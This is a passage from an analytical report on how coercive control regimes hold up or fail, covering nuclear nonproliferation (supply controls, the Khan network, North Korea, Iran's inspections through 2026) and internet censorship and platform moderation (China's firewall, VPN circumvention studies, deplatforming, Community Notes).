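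Kemp would keep the controls because they limit access to better centrifuges and other routes to a weapon, and they force a state to spend time solving problems that an import would have solved. During that time, inspectors may discover the program and diplomats may persuade the government to stop. Some of the physicists who built the first bomb, including Niels Bohr and Robert Oppenheimer, likewise expected controls to be only a temporary hurdle.

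### Foreign help

In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig found that states that received what he calls sensitive assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than similar states that did not. This assistance includes help with designing weapons or building plants that can produce material for them. France gave this kind of help to Israel, and China gave it to Pakistan.

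In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 agreements for peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed in building weapons, especially if they faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying an ordinary reactor seemed to raise the risk. This is a problem for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because peaceful help is part of what it offers members for giving up weapons.

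Both studies have trouble separating cause from effect. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek nuclear agreements, and a supplier may help a state it would like to see armed. The statistics also depend on few cases, since only about ten states have ever built nuclear weapons. In 2016 Mark Bell re-examined the factors that earlier statistical studies had linked to proliferation and found that few of the links persisted when he varied the analysis.

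In a 2017 article, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programs had not been significantly more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Such programs make a country more capable of building a bomb, but they also make a secret weapons effort easier to discover and give the country more to lose if suppliers cut it off.

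Miller measured countries' energy programs and Fuhrmann measured their cooperation agreements, so both could be partly right. A country that signs an agreement for a research reactor gains some skill without coming to depend on foreign fuel for its electricity. If that dependence is what restrains states, selling them power reactors under inspection may be safer than refusing to trade with them.

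### Sanctions that nobody sees

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argues that the threat of sanctions works mainly on governments that never start a nuclear weapons program. In his view, it is therefore misleading to judge sanctions only by the countries under them, such as North Korea, Pakistan and Iran, which all continued their programs despite severe penalties.

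The United States made the threat credible in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws requiring the government to cut off aid to states seeking the means to make nuclear weapons. Using data on countries from 1950 to 2000 and a new list of American sanctions, Miller found that states that depended heavily on the United States for trade or protection became much less likely to begin a program. Most governments that went ahead were isolated and had little to lose, and sanctions rarely stopped them.

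South Korea and Taiwan are his main examples of pressure that worked. Both explored nuclear weapons in the 1970s while relying on American protection, and both backed down after Washington made clear that the relationship was at risk. This pressure was coercive, but it required only a handful of officials to threaten a government, and hardly anyone in either country noticed.

A weakness of Miller's explanation, which he acknowledges in his title, is that a successful threat leaves little to observe. A state that was never going to build a bomb looks the same as one that sanctions deterred. South Korea and Taiwan are useful cases because both governments had begun working toward a bomb before they stopped.

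### Badly run programs

The political scientist Jacques Hymans noticed that weapons projects have become less successful as technology has spread. According to *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, which updates figures from his earlier book, all the dedicated weapons projects that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three succeeded, and those took much longer.

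Later nuclear weapons projects were no faster than earlier ones, which suggests that access to technology was not the main obstacle. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans blames the governments that ran them. A weapons project needs large numbers of scientists who can work together for years, admit mistakes and tell their superiors bad news. Many of the later projects took place under rulers who interfered constantly, rewarded loyalty over competence and frightened their own experts. On this view, some dictators ruined their programs through mismanagement, without inspections being the cause.

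Organized controls on supply could also explain why the projects that Hymans finds slow took so long. The treaty came into force in 1970 and suppliers began coordinating soon afterwards, so these projects were the first to face such controls. Libya supports Hymans's explanation, because it bought a great deal of foreign equipment and made almost no progress with it. Iraq is more ambiguous, because its program suffered from bad management but had made real progress before the Gulf War interrupted it.

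Kemp accepts a version of the same point. He thinks the remaining difficulty is managing a research program, and that this held back Libya and possibly Iraq. He adds that technology controls can make this internal weakness worse, because a badly managed project struggles when it has to make things for itself.

The rival explanations are therefore more compatible than the dispute suggests. Supply controls probably had most effect by hindering badly run states and delaying the others. Well-run states could have got around the controls, but most chose not to, in some cases because of American protection and the threat of losing it. The scarcity of fissile material helped by giving inspectors and diplomats time. But the chokepoint does not explain the whole difference between the nine states that have nuclear weapons and the 25 that Kennedy warned of.

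### The Khan network

The regime's worst leak came through Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco. He took Urenco's designs home and became a national hero for his part in Pakistan's weapons program. From the late 1980s, he and a group of middlemen sold designs and equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

The suppliers had designed their controls on the assumption that sensitive goods would come from a few advanced countries whose governments wanted to stop the trade. Khan's associates bought and made parts in places where governments watched such trade less closely, including Dubai and Malaysia, and shipped them through several countries. Officials in each country saw only a small part of the business. American and British intelligence had been watching the network for some time, and in October 2003 they had a ship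 carrying equipment to Libya diverted to Italy. Libya gave up its weapons program two months later. In February 2004 Khan confessed on television, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him.

Khan's leaked designs could be copied, as PGP and DeCSS could. Anyone with a copy of that software could use it, but a buyer of the designs still had to make or import the equipment, obtain uranium and run a complicated plant for years. The leak gave Libya, Iran and North Korea a head start. Libya failed, and some of what it had bought was still in crates when inspectors arrived. Iran took more than twenty years to reach the position it held in 2025. North Korea did get weapons, but it had first produced plutonium in a reactor it built itself.

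The Security Council responded in April 2004 with a resolution requiring every country to adopt laws and border controls to prevent the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to private groups. This increased coercion because the Council's 15 members wrote the rule for all states, including those that had never agreed to it.

### North Korea leaves the treaty

The audit worked in North Korea. Soon after inspections began in 1992, inspectors concluded that the country had produced more plutonium than it had admitted. They asked to see two sites that might explain the difference, and the government refused.

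North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the decision. Under a 1994 agreement, it froze its plutonium program in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors, with inspectors present to monitor the freeze. The agreement collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment effort. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed no penalty for the withdrawal.

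North Korea could therefore accept nuclear help as a member, learn from it, and leave legally when inspections became inconvenient. Governments have discussed ways to close this gap, such as requiring a state that leaves to return equipment it received as a member, but they have not changed the treaty. Many members would resist a change, because the right to withdraw is one reason they were willing to join.

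The damage also remained limited. South Korea and Japan both have the skills to build a nuclear bomb, but neither has done so. Both have an American security guarantee, which supports the view that politics explains much of their restraint.

### Iran before the bombing

Iran's dispute with inspectors began in 2002, when an exiled opposition group revealed undeclared nuclear sites. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and years of sanctions followed. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its enrichment to 3.67 percent, suitable for power stations, and accepted unusually thorough inspections. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping its commitments. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year.

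In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, so the International Atomic Energy Agency lost access to undeclared sites and to the workshops where Iran made centrifuges. Iran also became the only state without nuclear weapons to produce uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent considered weapons-grade.

Inspectors could still see Iran's declared uranium stock. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent on June 13, 2025, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, has said that this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, but stressed that this did not mean Iran had one.

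On June 12, 2025, the board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors had planned to visit the plant on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States joined the bombing on June 22.

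### What inspectors can no longer see

The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, Grossi told the board (IAEA, 2025). Then the board passed another resolution demanding information about the uranium, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

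The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, and the agency again stopped its work in Iran. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum setting out terms for ending the war. Grossi announced that inspections would go ahead, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026), but the bombed sites stayed closed. Since then inspectors have visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

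Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes the latest IAEA report, which Grossi sent to member states on November 13. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, so inspectors had by then missed about 17 in a row. News stories still give the size of Iran's stock as 440.9 kilograms, which is an estimate for the day the bombing began. In its June report, the agency said it could provide no information on the stock's current size, composition or whereabouts. It also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is.

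The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that outsiders knew were operating. But the agency and Western governments believe most of the uranium is intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Satellite images showed regular traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

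### Tehran's case and the Western case

Iran argues that the attackers caused the problem. In November 2026 its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran would mean "reversing cause and effect", according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by PressTV, an Iranian state broadcaster. The agency's member states had declared decades earlier that an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates international law. Iran complains that the agency never condemned these attacks, and on November 29 Iran's nuclear chief ruled out inspections of sites under threat or attack until the agency condemns them, according to PressTV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026).

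Iran also fears that inspections would help the next attack. The United States sits on the board that receives inspection reports, its president has publicly threatened Iran's nuclear sites, and it offers up to $20 million for information about the program. Iran says it remains committed to resuming full inspections when legal and practical conditions allow.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling", according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. They cite Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning. The agency maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Western officials also suspect that uranium traces at undeclared sites come from a secret weapons program that ended in 2003. Iran had failed to explain the traces for years before it was bombed.

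In September 2026 the IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) notes that sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them. In response, Iran's foreign ministry blamed any "non-compliance" on the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

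The ministry's answer cannot be entirely right, because Iran was already hiding things from the agency, and the board made its finding the day before the first strike. But the timing supports Iran's account of the uranium itself, since inspectors could see nearly all of the declared stock until the bombing and have seen none of it since. Iran could probably let them count the uranium without revealing much that would help an attacker, and the agency has suggested returning in gradual steps. Iran's fear of renewed attack is still reasonable, because it has been attacked twice.

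### Force and inspection

Before Iran, force also affected what inspectors could learn in Iraq, where Israel destroyed a reactor under construction in 1981. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret weapons program in earnest. Israel's defenders reply that the reactor might have given him a bomb sooner.

The Syrian case supports them better. Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in 2007, and Syria allowed the International Atomic Energy Agency one visit to the site and then mostly refused to cooperate. Inspectors learned little, but Syria apparently never rebuilt the reactor.

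Iraq's defeat in war in 1991 had the opposite effect on inspections. The ceasefire terms required the government to open any site to inspectors, who found and dismantled the program that ordinary safeguards had missed. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. During that time Western intelligence agencies came to believe that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programs. The United States and Britain invaded in 2003, largely because of that belief, and found no such programs.

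Force therefore gave inspectors access when the loser had to accept their terms. In Iran, in Syria and in Iraq in 1998, it left the government in place with more to hide and less reason to cooperate. If Iran's uranium survived, the strikes caused inspectors to lose track of it.

### Little intrusion, and a need for consent

Few people deal with the safeguards regime directly, because inspectors cover only about 1,300 sites worldwide and do not have to monitor how anyone uses the electricity.

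Enforcement has been much harsher than inspection. UN sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s impoverished millions of people who had no influence over the weapons program, and Iranians have lived with sanctions for most of two decades. The wars over Iraqi and Iranian weapons also killed people. Most of this suffering came from disputes with two governments, so it does not show that counting uranium requires such measures. But inspectors cannot force a government to comply, so the response to a refusal is part of the control system.

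States have a different complaint, that the treaty is unequal. India has always called it discriminatory, and the five recognized nuclear powers still have their weapons more than fifty years after they promised to negotiate toward disarmament. The treaty depends on its members' consent, so it is weaker if many of them think the nuclear powers have not kept their promise.

On brittleness, the nuclear record is closer to the worked example's gate for technology that nobody can copy. Hymans counts ten weapons projects since 1970, three of which succeeded. That is far worse than a gate that stops 99 percent of attempts, and three successes with nuclear weapons are serious. But no success opened the way for everyone else, and safeguards elsewhere continued after each one.

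Failures can still be linked, because one country's bomb gives its rivals a reason to want one. China's 1964 test helped persuade India to seek a bomb, and India's 1974 test spurred on Pakistan. In 2018 the Saudi crown prince said his country would follow as soon as possible if Iran developed a bomb. Each step in this kind of spread has so far taken a decade or more, which is slow compared with the spread of a leaked file, and alliances can interrupt it.

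Distributed defense is a poor alternative to controlling nuclear weapons. Hospitals, shelters and missile defenses could save some lives, but none would make a nuclear attack tolerable. Critics who prefer resilience to control therefore have their weakest case here, and Kapoor and Narayanan do not try to make it.

The regime lasted because most governments wanted it to, and it fails where a government no longer does. Even Iran has kept one plant open to inspectors, who could still visit the Bushehr reactor in September 2026, in the middle of a war. The reactor runs on Russian uranium, and members of the suppliers' group are supposed to sell fuel only to countries that accept inspections. Iran needs the electricity, which may be why it kept allowing inspections there.

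## Internet censorship and platform moderation

China's internet censorship is the hardest case for the claim that coercive control is brittle. It restricts more than a billion people, nearly all of whom have done no harm. People get around it every day, yet it has lasted for more than twenty years.

Inside China, officials control what people read mainly through companies. A social network that leaves forbidden posts up risks its business, so it pays staff to remove them. Foreign publishers are harder to threaten, so the government filters traffic entering the country with the Great Firewall. Chen and Yang (2018) reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship* that the firewall blocked 161 of the world's 1,000 most visited websites, including Google, YouTube and Facebook.

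China's internet censorship is authoritarian control in this report's sense. It is precautionary, it reaches almost everyone, and people punished for evading it have no effective legal recourse, according to *IV. Evading the Locknet* by Jessica Batke, an editor at the magazine ChinaFile, and Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University.

### A wall with holes

Most people who get through the firewall use a virtual private network, or VPN. It sends their encrypted traffic to a server abroad, which fetches the forbidden page and passes it back, so the censor sees only the server's address. The censors therefore try to find and block these servers. In 2009 they read the public list of servers that volunteers ran for Tor, a free tool, and blocked them all. Since at least 2011 they have also used software that looks for signs such as traffic that seems too random to be ordinary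 browsing. The software can then contact a suspected server, posing as a user, and block it if the reply confirms the suspicion.

Sellers have adapted by offering black-market services that Chinese users call "airports" because they connect people to a foreign internet. The services cost 15 to 188 yuan a month (about $2 to $26), and some have tens of thousands of customers.

Censors can close a hole in China's firewall, unlike the break in DVD encryption, which became irreversible once people could copy DeCSS, the program that broke it. A VPN can also be copied, but it has to keep working every day, and a popular one attracts the censors. Lantern, a foreign service, had more than 4 million users a month in China at the start of 2023 and fewer than half a million two years later. Small services survive, perhaps because officials don't think they are worth the effort.

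People evading the firewall have sometimes depended on a chokepoint too. In the 2010s, apps such as Signal disguised their traffic as visits to Amazon or Google, which China was reluctant to block. In 2018 both companies changed their systems to prevent this. Batke and Edelson note that some observers attribute the changes to pressure from Russia.

### Fear, friction and flooding

In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts explains how a leaky censorship system can work through three methods, which she calls fear, friction and flooding. Governments using fear threaten to punish people for spreading or reading something. With friction, they make information slower, more expensive or more troublesome to get. With flooding, they publish large amounts of other material to distract people from it.

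A drawback of censorship through fear is that people notice it. China Books Review's *Behind the Great Firewall* reports Molly Roberts's finding that censoring users' posts made them more likely to keep posting on the topic. Frightened people also tell the government less about what they think. In *Molly Roberts on Censored*, an interview with the Asia Experts Forum, Roberts says that the Chinese government therefore uses fear against opinion leaders and journalists.

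Friction and flooding affect everyone else. Roberts told Henry Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction* that both reroute people without making the censorship obvious. A page might load slowly just because of a bad connection, for example. Roberts compares friction to a tax that people will pay for information they really want, but most don't want it enough. According to her research, about 30 percent of Chinese internet users knew that the firewall existed, and 5 percent had crossed it.

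On this account, gaps in the firewall may even help it last. People who badly need foreign websites, such as scientists and exporters, can usually reach them, so they have less reason to oppose the firewall.

### How few people cross

In surveys, the estimated share of Chinese internet users who evade the firewall fell from about 30 percent in 2015 and 2018 to about 3 percent in 2022. Some of these surveys were small or had unexplained methods. But the government began a crackdown on VPNs in 2017, so part of the fall is probably real.

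Better evidence came from a leak. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* reports that more than 500 gigabytes of internal files became public on September 11, 2025. The files came from Geedge Networks, a company that builds censorship systems, and a state laboratory that works on China's firewall. They included weekly reports on internet traffic in Xinjiang, in the northwest, for the first seven months of 2023.

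Batke and Edelson (2026), in *Behind the Great Firewall*, found that foreign traffic averaged just over 4 percent of the total entering or leaving the region, and never reached 6 percent. The five most popular Chinese apps had 25 times as many users as the five most popular foreign ones and carried 1,000 times as much data. Many attempts to reach foreign sites failed. About 48,000 users a day connected to Google but exchanged an average of 1.7 megabytes each, less than a single search usually takes.

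One estimate is that probably a few percent of people in China use VPNs. Xinjiang is far from typical, because the government has severely punished people there just for having WhatsApp on their phones. But even if use elsewhere were two or three times higher than there, it would probably still be below 10 percent. It is unclear from these figures how much of the low use is due to the firewall and how much to satisfaction with Chinese apps.

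### Free access for students

The economists Chen and Yang tested what would happen if people could get past China's firewall. They randomly assigned 1,800 university students in Beijing either to keep their censored internet or to receive a free tool for bypassing the firewall for 18 months. For four months, some students with the tool also received modest rewards for visiting blocked Western news sites. The researchers could see which foreign sites the students with the tool visited.

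Nearly half of the students who got only the free tool never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked news sites. Cost can't have been the main obstacle, since commercial tools cost at most $25 a month and some were free.

Students who had received the rewards kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped, and they trusted it more. About 23 percent of the newly exposed students paid for their own access when the experiment ended. The rewarded students also became more skeptical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy. Access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th to the 55th percentile in Chen and Yang's combined ranking of these measures. More of the rewarded students planned to go to graduate school abroad, but they were no more likely to plan to protest.

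Students who read foreign news did not spread it far. If a student actively read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. At that rate, a student would need about eight friends as close as a roommate to inform one more person on average.

Chen and Yang put these results into a simple model. Censorship would survive if a much larger share of students had free access, but it could fail if all of them had both access and encouragement, because enough would then read and discuss foreign news to inform the whole student population. The system is fragile in this one respect because it depends on people underestimating what they are missing.

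The experiment studied students in Beijing, who are unlike most Chinese people. The model also assumes that the government's response stays fixed, although officials would surely notice if every student started reading *The New York Times*. Chen and Yang infer that fear did not cause the low demand, because modest rewards were enough to raise it. But a tool supplied by researchers may have seemed safer than one bought from a stranger on the black market.

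### Instagram disappears

On September 29, 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram, which millions of people had been using freely. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts used posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China to study how people responded to the block.

The number of people in Hobbs and Roberts's sample who posted to Instagram each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376. The 53 percent who stayed needed a VPN. The app VPN Express rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China on September 28 to the sixth the next day. Hobbs and Roberts estimated that 8 to 16 million people crossed the firewall to keep using Instagram, though that figure relies on rough guesses about how many users there were and how many tagged their posts.

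People in China who used a VPN to reach Instagram after the government blocked it could also reach other blocked sites. On the day of the block, sign-ups from China on Twitter, which had been blocked since 2009, rose by more than 600 percent. The new users mostly followed entertainers and athletes. They rarely mentioned Hong Kong politics on their first day, but by the second they did so about as often as established users. Views of blocked pages on the Chinese-language Wikipedia also rose, including pages about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

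The protests themselves do not appear to have sent people to Twitter for news, since Twitter use in mainland China did not rise noticeably in the first two days of protest and did not jump in Hong Kong on the day of the block. Hobbs and Roberts call what happened a gateway effect, as distinct from the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes people curious about it. Fewer people used Instagram after the block, so censorship had not made it more attractive. Those who stayed did so out of habit, and getting around the block also gave them access to material they had never looked for.

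Some effects of the block lasted for years. Among Twitter users who discussed the dissident Liu Xiaobo when he died in 2017, about three times as many had joined in the week after the block as in an ordinary week. But the government also regained some control. VPN services began to report disruption in November 2014, and officials had reportedly upgraded the firewall by January 2015.

### A crisis instead of a block

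In January 2020, frightened people in China wanted news that official sources were slow to give. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) measured how Twitter use changed after the lockdown of Wuhan on January 23. The number of people posting in Chinese from inside China rose by about 40 percent at first and stayed 10 percent higher afterwards, which suggests some 320,000 new users if people who tag their posts with a location are typical of the rest. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, use doubled and was still double a month later.

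The newcomers again found political content beyond what they had come for. By the end of the lockdown, citizen journalists and political bloggers had gained 3.6 times as many new followers from China as they otherwise would have. A year later, almost nine in ten of the new followers of these and other politically sensitive accounts were still following them.

Crises make people everywhere read more news, so Chang and colleagues compared Wikipedia page views in five languages. The table shows how daily views during lockdown differed from those in December 2019. The figures for pages about leaders are relative to the rest of Wikipedia in the same language.

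| Language | All pages | Current leaders | Historical leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Up 9% | Up 86% | Up 42% |
| Persian | Up 42% | No clear change | Down 18% |
| Russian | Up 23% | Up 73% | Down 10% |
| German | Up 16% | Up 136% | Up 21% |
| Italian | Up 47% | Up 229% | Up 17% |

Readers of German and Italian Wikipedia were even more interested in their current leaders than readers of Chinese Wikipedia were. Readers of Chinese Wikipedia stood out for their interest in past leaders, who had no connection with the virus. Some of that interest may have been ordinary, since it also rose in German and Italian, but only by about half as much. The Chinese figures also include readers outside China.

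### Sudden and gradual control

According to APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, Roberts concludes that friction has an "Achilles heel". During crises, or when censorship is sudden and visible, people make an effort they normally wouldn't.

Censorship that works because people don't bother to evade it relies on habit. Most Chinese internet users have no reason to visit Twitter, so blocking it doesn't disrupt their routines. Blocking Instagram interrupted a routine, and people learned to use a VPN to restore it. Hobbs and Roberts expect this to happen when a block is sudden, people have no good substitute, and they are unlikely to be punished for evading it.

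Google is the main example of the gradual method. After a dispute in 2010, the Chinese government slowed the company's services for years before blocking them outright in 2014. Hobbs and Roberts suggest that this may have gradually led people to stop using Google, but nobody measured the effect as carefully as that of the Instagram block. The evidence that sudden control backfires is therefore much stronger than the evidence that gradual control doesn't. The long decline in VPN use since 2017 does support the claim that gradual control avoids a backlash, because officials removed the tools while Chinese apps replaced the foreign ones.

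Russia repeated China's Instagram mistake on a larger scale in April 2018, when it ordered internet providers to block the messaging app Telegram. Telegram moved to new IP addresses at Amazon and Google, and the regulator blocked millions of the two companies' addresses, which disrupted shops, banks and games. Telegram kept working and gained users, and Russia lifted the ban in 2020. In 2025 it moved more slowly, first restricting calls on Telegram and WhatsApp while promoting a state-backed substitute called MAX.

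### The leak and the campus crackdown

The 2025 leak from Geedge also tested the firewall's brittleness. It revealed source code and work logs from people who build the firewall, and many systems depend on keeping such material secret. The firewall kept working because its strength comes from its position on the network and officials can change its software. It therefore follows Kerckhoffs's advice that a system should not depend on secrecy.

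China's firewall is also becoming less of a single system. Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System* describes separate provincial systems in Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Fujian and reports that Geedge has supplied networks in Myanmar, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia. If these all run similar software, one flaw could help people evade censorship in several countries at once.

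More recently, officials have relied more on fear. China Digital Times' *【立此存照】“使用即违法”* (2026), a timeline of posts from X, describes universities, hospitals and government offices tightening their rules since September 2026. A finance university in Beijing told students that merely using a VPN is illegal and that a record of it could affect scholarships and government jobs. A medical university in Guangxi shared an article about a student who received twelve months' probation for repeatedly crossing the firewall and posting screenshots to a dormitory chat group. A college in Yiwu awarded a 170,000-yuan contract for a system that profiles users and recognizes at least 200 "airports" (commercial proxy services).

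The rules also catch people who aren't trying to evade censorship. One student in Zhejiang wrote that their university called them in for questioning after they used the campus network, without a VPN, to apply for visas on the New Zealand and Australian immigration sites.

China Digital Times' *【CDT周报】第292期* (2026) interprets the change as a shift from blocking toward investigating and catching people. The site opposes censorship and is on the Yiwu system's list of sites to watch for, but its interpretation is based on the institutions' own tender documents. The evidence for individual punishments is weaker because some of it comes from anonymous posts.

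The traffic figures suggest that the control may be growing harsher because it has worked on most people, rather than because it is failing. If only a few percent of people cross the firewall, friction has already deterred almost everyone it can, and those who still cross are willing to pay for an "airport" (a subscription proxy service). Officials who want to stop them too have little left to use except punishment.

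### Lists, bans and owners

Social networks also control what millions of people can read, but their problem differs from China's because their users can leave and most of what they remove is harmful or unwanted. Their removal of child sexual abuse images is the most widely accepted. Since 2009, companies have used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft program that turns a picture into a numerical fingerprint and can still recognize it after resizing or slight changes. Child-protection organizations keep lists of fingerprints of abuse images, and companies compare new uploads with them.

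The list is central, but hundreds of companies carry out the checks on their own systems, so one company's failure does not expose the rest. A mistake in the list, however, affects everyone who uses it. In December 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation added a Wikipedia page to the list of addresses that British internet providers blocked, because the page showed a 1976 rock album cover with a picture of a naked child. The providers' filters then made many British readers appear to come from a few shared addresses, and for several days most of them could not edit Wikipedia without an account. The foundation withdrew the entry after four days of public criticism. People noticed the error because it involved a famous website. An error involving an obscure photograph would be much harder to find, since outsiders can't legally inspect a collection of abuse images.

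Lists of banned material miss new items until somebody adds them, and uploaders can alter listed items to avoid a match. After a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours. It blocked 1.2 million of them at upload, so the filtering was useful even though about 300,000 copies got through at first. Facebook later shared fingerprints of more than 800 different versions with other companies.

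Platforms also ban whole communities. In 2015 the discussion site Reddit closed two forums, one devoted to mocking fat people and one to racism against Black people. In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues used more than 100 million posts and comments to compare members of the banned forums with similar users elsewhere on the site. More members than expected left Reddit. Those who stayed used at least 80 percent less hate speech, as measured by a list of words typical of the banned forums. The forums they moved to saw no significant increase in hate speech.

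In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. One supported Donald Trump and the other was for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Both shrank, with fewer posts, active members and newcomers, but the Trump supporters' posts showed more signs of hostility and radicalization after the move. People later used the pro-Trump website to discuss plans for the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

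Closing a whole platform had less effect. When Amazon stopped hosting Parler that month, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tracked the browsing of a panel of Americans in *Deplatforming Did Not Decrease Parler Users' Activity on Fringe Social Media* (2023). Parler's users became 11 percentage points more likely to visit other fringe networks on a given day on their computers, and 16 points more likely on their phones. Their total use of fringe networks did not fall. The British block on the Pirate Bay had a similar result. Fringe networks offered a close substitute for Parler, while members of a Reddit forum lost the site's large audience.

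Another weakness of central moderation is that the owner can undo it with one decision. Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in October 2022 and soon offered an amnesty to suspended accounts. Daniel Hickey and colleagues (2025) found that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50 percent higher in the months after the purchase than before it. They could not tie the rise to any particular decision, but outsiders had not defeated the old rules.

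### Crowd-written notes

In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would stop paying fact-checkers in the United States and rely instead on notes written by users, as X does. It also admitted that one or two in every ten of its removals might have been mistakes.

On X, volunteers write a note to correct or add context to a post, and other volunteers rate it. A simple majority vote would let the larger political side win, so the system looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

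μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

where μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the user tends to be, and f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints learned from past ratings. What remains, i_n, measures how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. X generally shows a note only if i_n is at least 0.40. If a note pleases one side and annoys the other, the last term explains the difference, and i_n stays low.

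Notes coerce almost nobody, because the post remains visible. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) studied 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged about 97 percent of them entirely correct. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) followed about 40,000 posts for which somebody had proposed a note, and compared posts that got one with a weighted mixture of similar posts that didn't. After a note appeared, people reposted the post about 46 percent less.

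Over a post's whole life, however, the reduction was only a little over a tenth, because most of the sharing had already happened. This helps explain why Yuwei Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no evidence that introducing notes had reduced engagement with misleading posts across the platform. Most proposed notes are never published. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025) examined 1.76 million notes and found that X had published fewer than one in ten. Meta reported in September 2025 that it had published 6 percent of the first 15,000 notes on its platforms.

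The requirement for agreement causes much of this delay and loss. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X has sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election that had accurate proposed notes. X had not shown the notes on 209 of these posts, which received 2.2 billion views. Notes are probably weakest on the most divisive subjects, where false claims may do the most damage.

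Requiring agreement across sides makes it harder for one side to take over Community Notes, but a minority of raters can still block notes. In simulations, Bao Tran Truong and colleagues (2025) found that a coordinated 5 to 20 percent of raters could suppress helpful notes of their choosing. X also owns the system, and in February 2025 Musk complained that governments and the media were gaming it and said he was working to fix this. X publishes the code and the ratings, though, so outsiders can check whether a change favors anyone. Companies rarely allow such checks on their own moderation decisions.

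The volunteers who write notes also depend on professional fact-checkers. Nadav Borenstein and colleagues (2025) found that at least one in twenty notes linked to a fact-checking organization. Those organizations lose income when platforms stop paying them, so replacing fact-checkers with volunteers may weaken the volunteers' work.

### Volunteers and illegal images

Some social networks have no owner who can set rules for everyone. On Mastodon, the best known, thousands of independent servers exchange posts, and each server's administrator decides what to allow and can block other servers entirely. When Gab, a network popular with the far right, moved to Mastodon's software in 2019, most of the other servers blocked it. This kept Gab's users from reaching most of the people they might have harassed, even though nobody could order Gab to close.

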